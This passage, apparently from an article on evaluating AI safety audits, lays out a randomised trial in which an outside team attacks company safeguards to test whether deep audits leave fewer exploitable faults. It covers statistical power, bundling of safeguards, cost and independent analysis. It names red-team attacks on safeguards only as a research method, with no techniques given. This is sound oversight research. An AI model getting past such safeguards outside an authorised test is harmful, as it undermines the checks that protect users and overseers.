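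If the second team gets past 30% of the safeguards that had only an ordinary audit, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if deep checks halve that rate to 15%. If the team gets past 36 of the 120 safeguards in the ordinary-audit group and 18 of the 120 in the deep-check group, the estimated effect is a fall of 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 25 points.

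Some safeguards share code, so a fix to one may also protect others. Auditors can group related safeguards into bundles and randomise whole bundles. With four safeguards in each bundle and a correlation of 0.1 within bundles, the smallest detectable fall increases to about 17 points. Four rounds over two years, each with new safeguards, would reduce it to about 9 points. If the rounds reused old safeguards, earlier repairs would make the groups compared in later rounds more alike.

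One company could run the trial alone, but with 40 safeguards it could detect the effect only if deep checks prevented nearly every failure. To get a useful answer within a year or two, the companies would have to agree on what counts as a safeguard and let the same outside team test all the safeguards by attacking them. That is a lot to ask of competitors, although they already meet under the accord to agree on standards.

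The work itself is manageable. In each round, the deep checks would take 600 working days and the second team's attacks another 240. That is nearly four years of work for one person, but METR alone has six people at Anthropic.

The result would show whether the extra depth leaves fewer faults for an attacker to use, which could help a regulator decide how much private information auditors need. Nobody would have to go without an audit, but for that reason the result would not show whether ordinary audits work. It would also leave out any benefit of deep checks that reaches the whole company, such as engineers becoming more careful with everything they build.

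Auditors shouldn't analyse the trial themselves, since they sell the service being tested. An independent organisation could do it instead. Ho and colleagues propose an AI equivalent of MDRC, a nonprofit that the Ford Foundation and US federal agencies helped to set up in the 1970s to run randomised trials of social programmes. They also want a fund to pay for trials that agencies can't afford. The US government's own small unit for such work, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, completed more than 120 evaluations from 2015 onwards but no longer exists.
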